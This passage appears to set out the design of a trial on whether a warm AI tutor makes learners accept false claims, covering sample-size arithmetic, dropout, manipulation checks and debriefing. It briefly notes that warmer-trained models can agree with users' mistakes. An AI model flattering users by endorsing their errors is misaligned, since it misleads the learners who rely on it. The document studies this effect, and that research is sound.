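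The tutor should be right 80% of the time instead of 50%, because frequent errors can make people suspicious. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success rate fell by about one point with each question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers.

Both versions of the tutor have to be equally accurate. Otherwise, learners with a warm tutor might believe more false claims only because they heard more of them. Researchers should write the test claims in advance and vary only the tone, keeping the details, hedges and length the same. Training or steering a model to be warmer can make it agree with users' mistakes, so experts who do not know which version they are reading should check a sample of replies for accuracy from the first eight weeks, when the tutor talks freely.

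After each session, learners see the claims again as plain sentences and state how likely each is to be true. They also choose which claims to include in a summary for another student, as a measure of reliance. The researcher can reward honest estimates by paying learners according to their Brier scores, though payment may also make them more careful than they would be at home.

The main outcome should be how often learners accept false claims they cannot check. Researchers should name it before the trial starts, so they cannot pick the most striking of many results afterwards.

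### How many learners it takes

Suppose that learners accept 40% of false claims with a neutral tutor and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50% with a warm one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each learner judges one claim, the number needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

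Asking each learner about ten claims gives more information than asking about one, but less than ten times as much, because a trusting learner tends to accept most of them. If *m* is the number of claims per learner and *r* is the correlation between one learner's answers, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten claims and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the trial needs about 1,080 answers, or 108 learners, per arm.

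| Effect to detect | False claims per learner | Learners in total |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth raises acceptance from 40% to 50% | 1 | 770 |
| The same | 10 | 216 |
| The same | 20 | 186 |
| Warmth's effect is 10 points larger after long contact | 1 | 3,080 |
| The same | 10 | 864 |
| Warmth's effect is 5 points larger after long contact | 10 | 3,456 |

Going from ten claims to twenty saves only 30 learners, and no number of claims would bring the total much below 154.

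The worry that rapport builds up over time is a claim that the effect of warmth depends on the length of contact, which statisticians call an interaction. To test it, researchers have to estimate the effect of warmth separately for short and long contact, each time with half the learners, and then compare two uncertain estimates. Detecting an interaction as large as the effect of warmth therefore takes about four times as many learners as detecting the effect of warmth, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. A trial with 216 learners that found no interaction would be weak evidence that there is none.

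Testing whether warmth matters more for claims that learners cannot check requires far fewer learners, because each learner judges both checkable and uncheckable claims. Comparing her answers across the two kinds cancels out her general tendency to accept claims. With ten false claims of each kind, about 62 learners per arm would be enough to detect a 10-point interaction, if learners' answers are as strongly correlated across the two kinds as within each.

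Small changes in discrimination are harder to measure. With 108 learners per arm, each judging ten true and ten false claims, the margin of error for a difference in d′ is roughly 0.3. A trial of this size would easily detect the shift in criterion in the example above, but the 0.07 fall in d′ would be too small to distinguish from no change.

### Dropout, checks and delayed tests

These totals count learners who finish. In the four-week British trial, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation completed the last session, and dropout was similar for all versions of the model. At that rate, the trial would need to start with about 950 learners for 864 to finish. A ten-week trial would probably lose more, and if only 31% finished, as in the Italian Talk2AI study, it would need to start with about 2,800.

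Uneven dropout is worse, because a larger sample does not correct it. Suppose warmth has no effect on belief, and half of all learners are trusting and accept 60% of false claims while the other half are sceptical and accept 20%. Both arms should then average 40%. If half the sceptics find the warm tutor annoying and leave, the average among the remaining learners in that arm rises to about 47%, and warmth appears to have an effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by paying learners to take the final test even if they stop using the tutor, and by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

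A manipulation check tests whether the experiment changed what it was supposed to change. Learners should rate the tutor's warmth, clarity and apparent expertise, and the clarity and expertise ratings should be about equal in both versions. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study with 297 people before their main trial and confirmed that the steered models seemed warmer or colder without becoming less coherent.

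They also tested whether users could undo the treatment by asking the model to act more like a friend or more like a tool. Models that had only been instructed in words changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models hardly changed. Over ten weeks, some students with a neutral tutor will surely ask it to be friendlier. Steering would keep it neutral, but researchers would have to monitor the tutor's accuracy closely.

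Researchers should also test the claims on a separate group of similar students who have time, tools and a reward for right answers. These students should do well on the checkable claims and no better than chance on the uncheckable ones. Researchers should use usage logs to confirm that learners in the long-contact group talked with the tutor for eight weeks, since many pupils with access to a tutor barely use it.

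Delayed tests would show whether the beliefs last. A student may accept a claim and forget it within days, or remember it a month later but forget that the tutor hedged it. Researchers could ask about the same claims after one week and after four, without mentioning the tutor.

A delayed test conflicts with prompt debriefing because false claims must stay uncorrected until the test. Researchers could limit the delay to a few harmless claims and correct the rest at the end of week ten. Learners who drop out also need the corrections, so researchers should have permission from the start to send them to everyone who takes part. A final test some weeks after the debriefing would show whether learners still believe any of the false claims.
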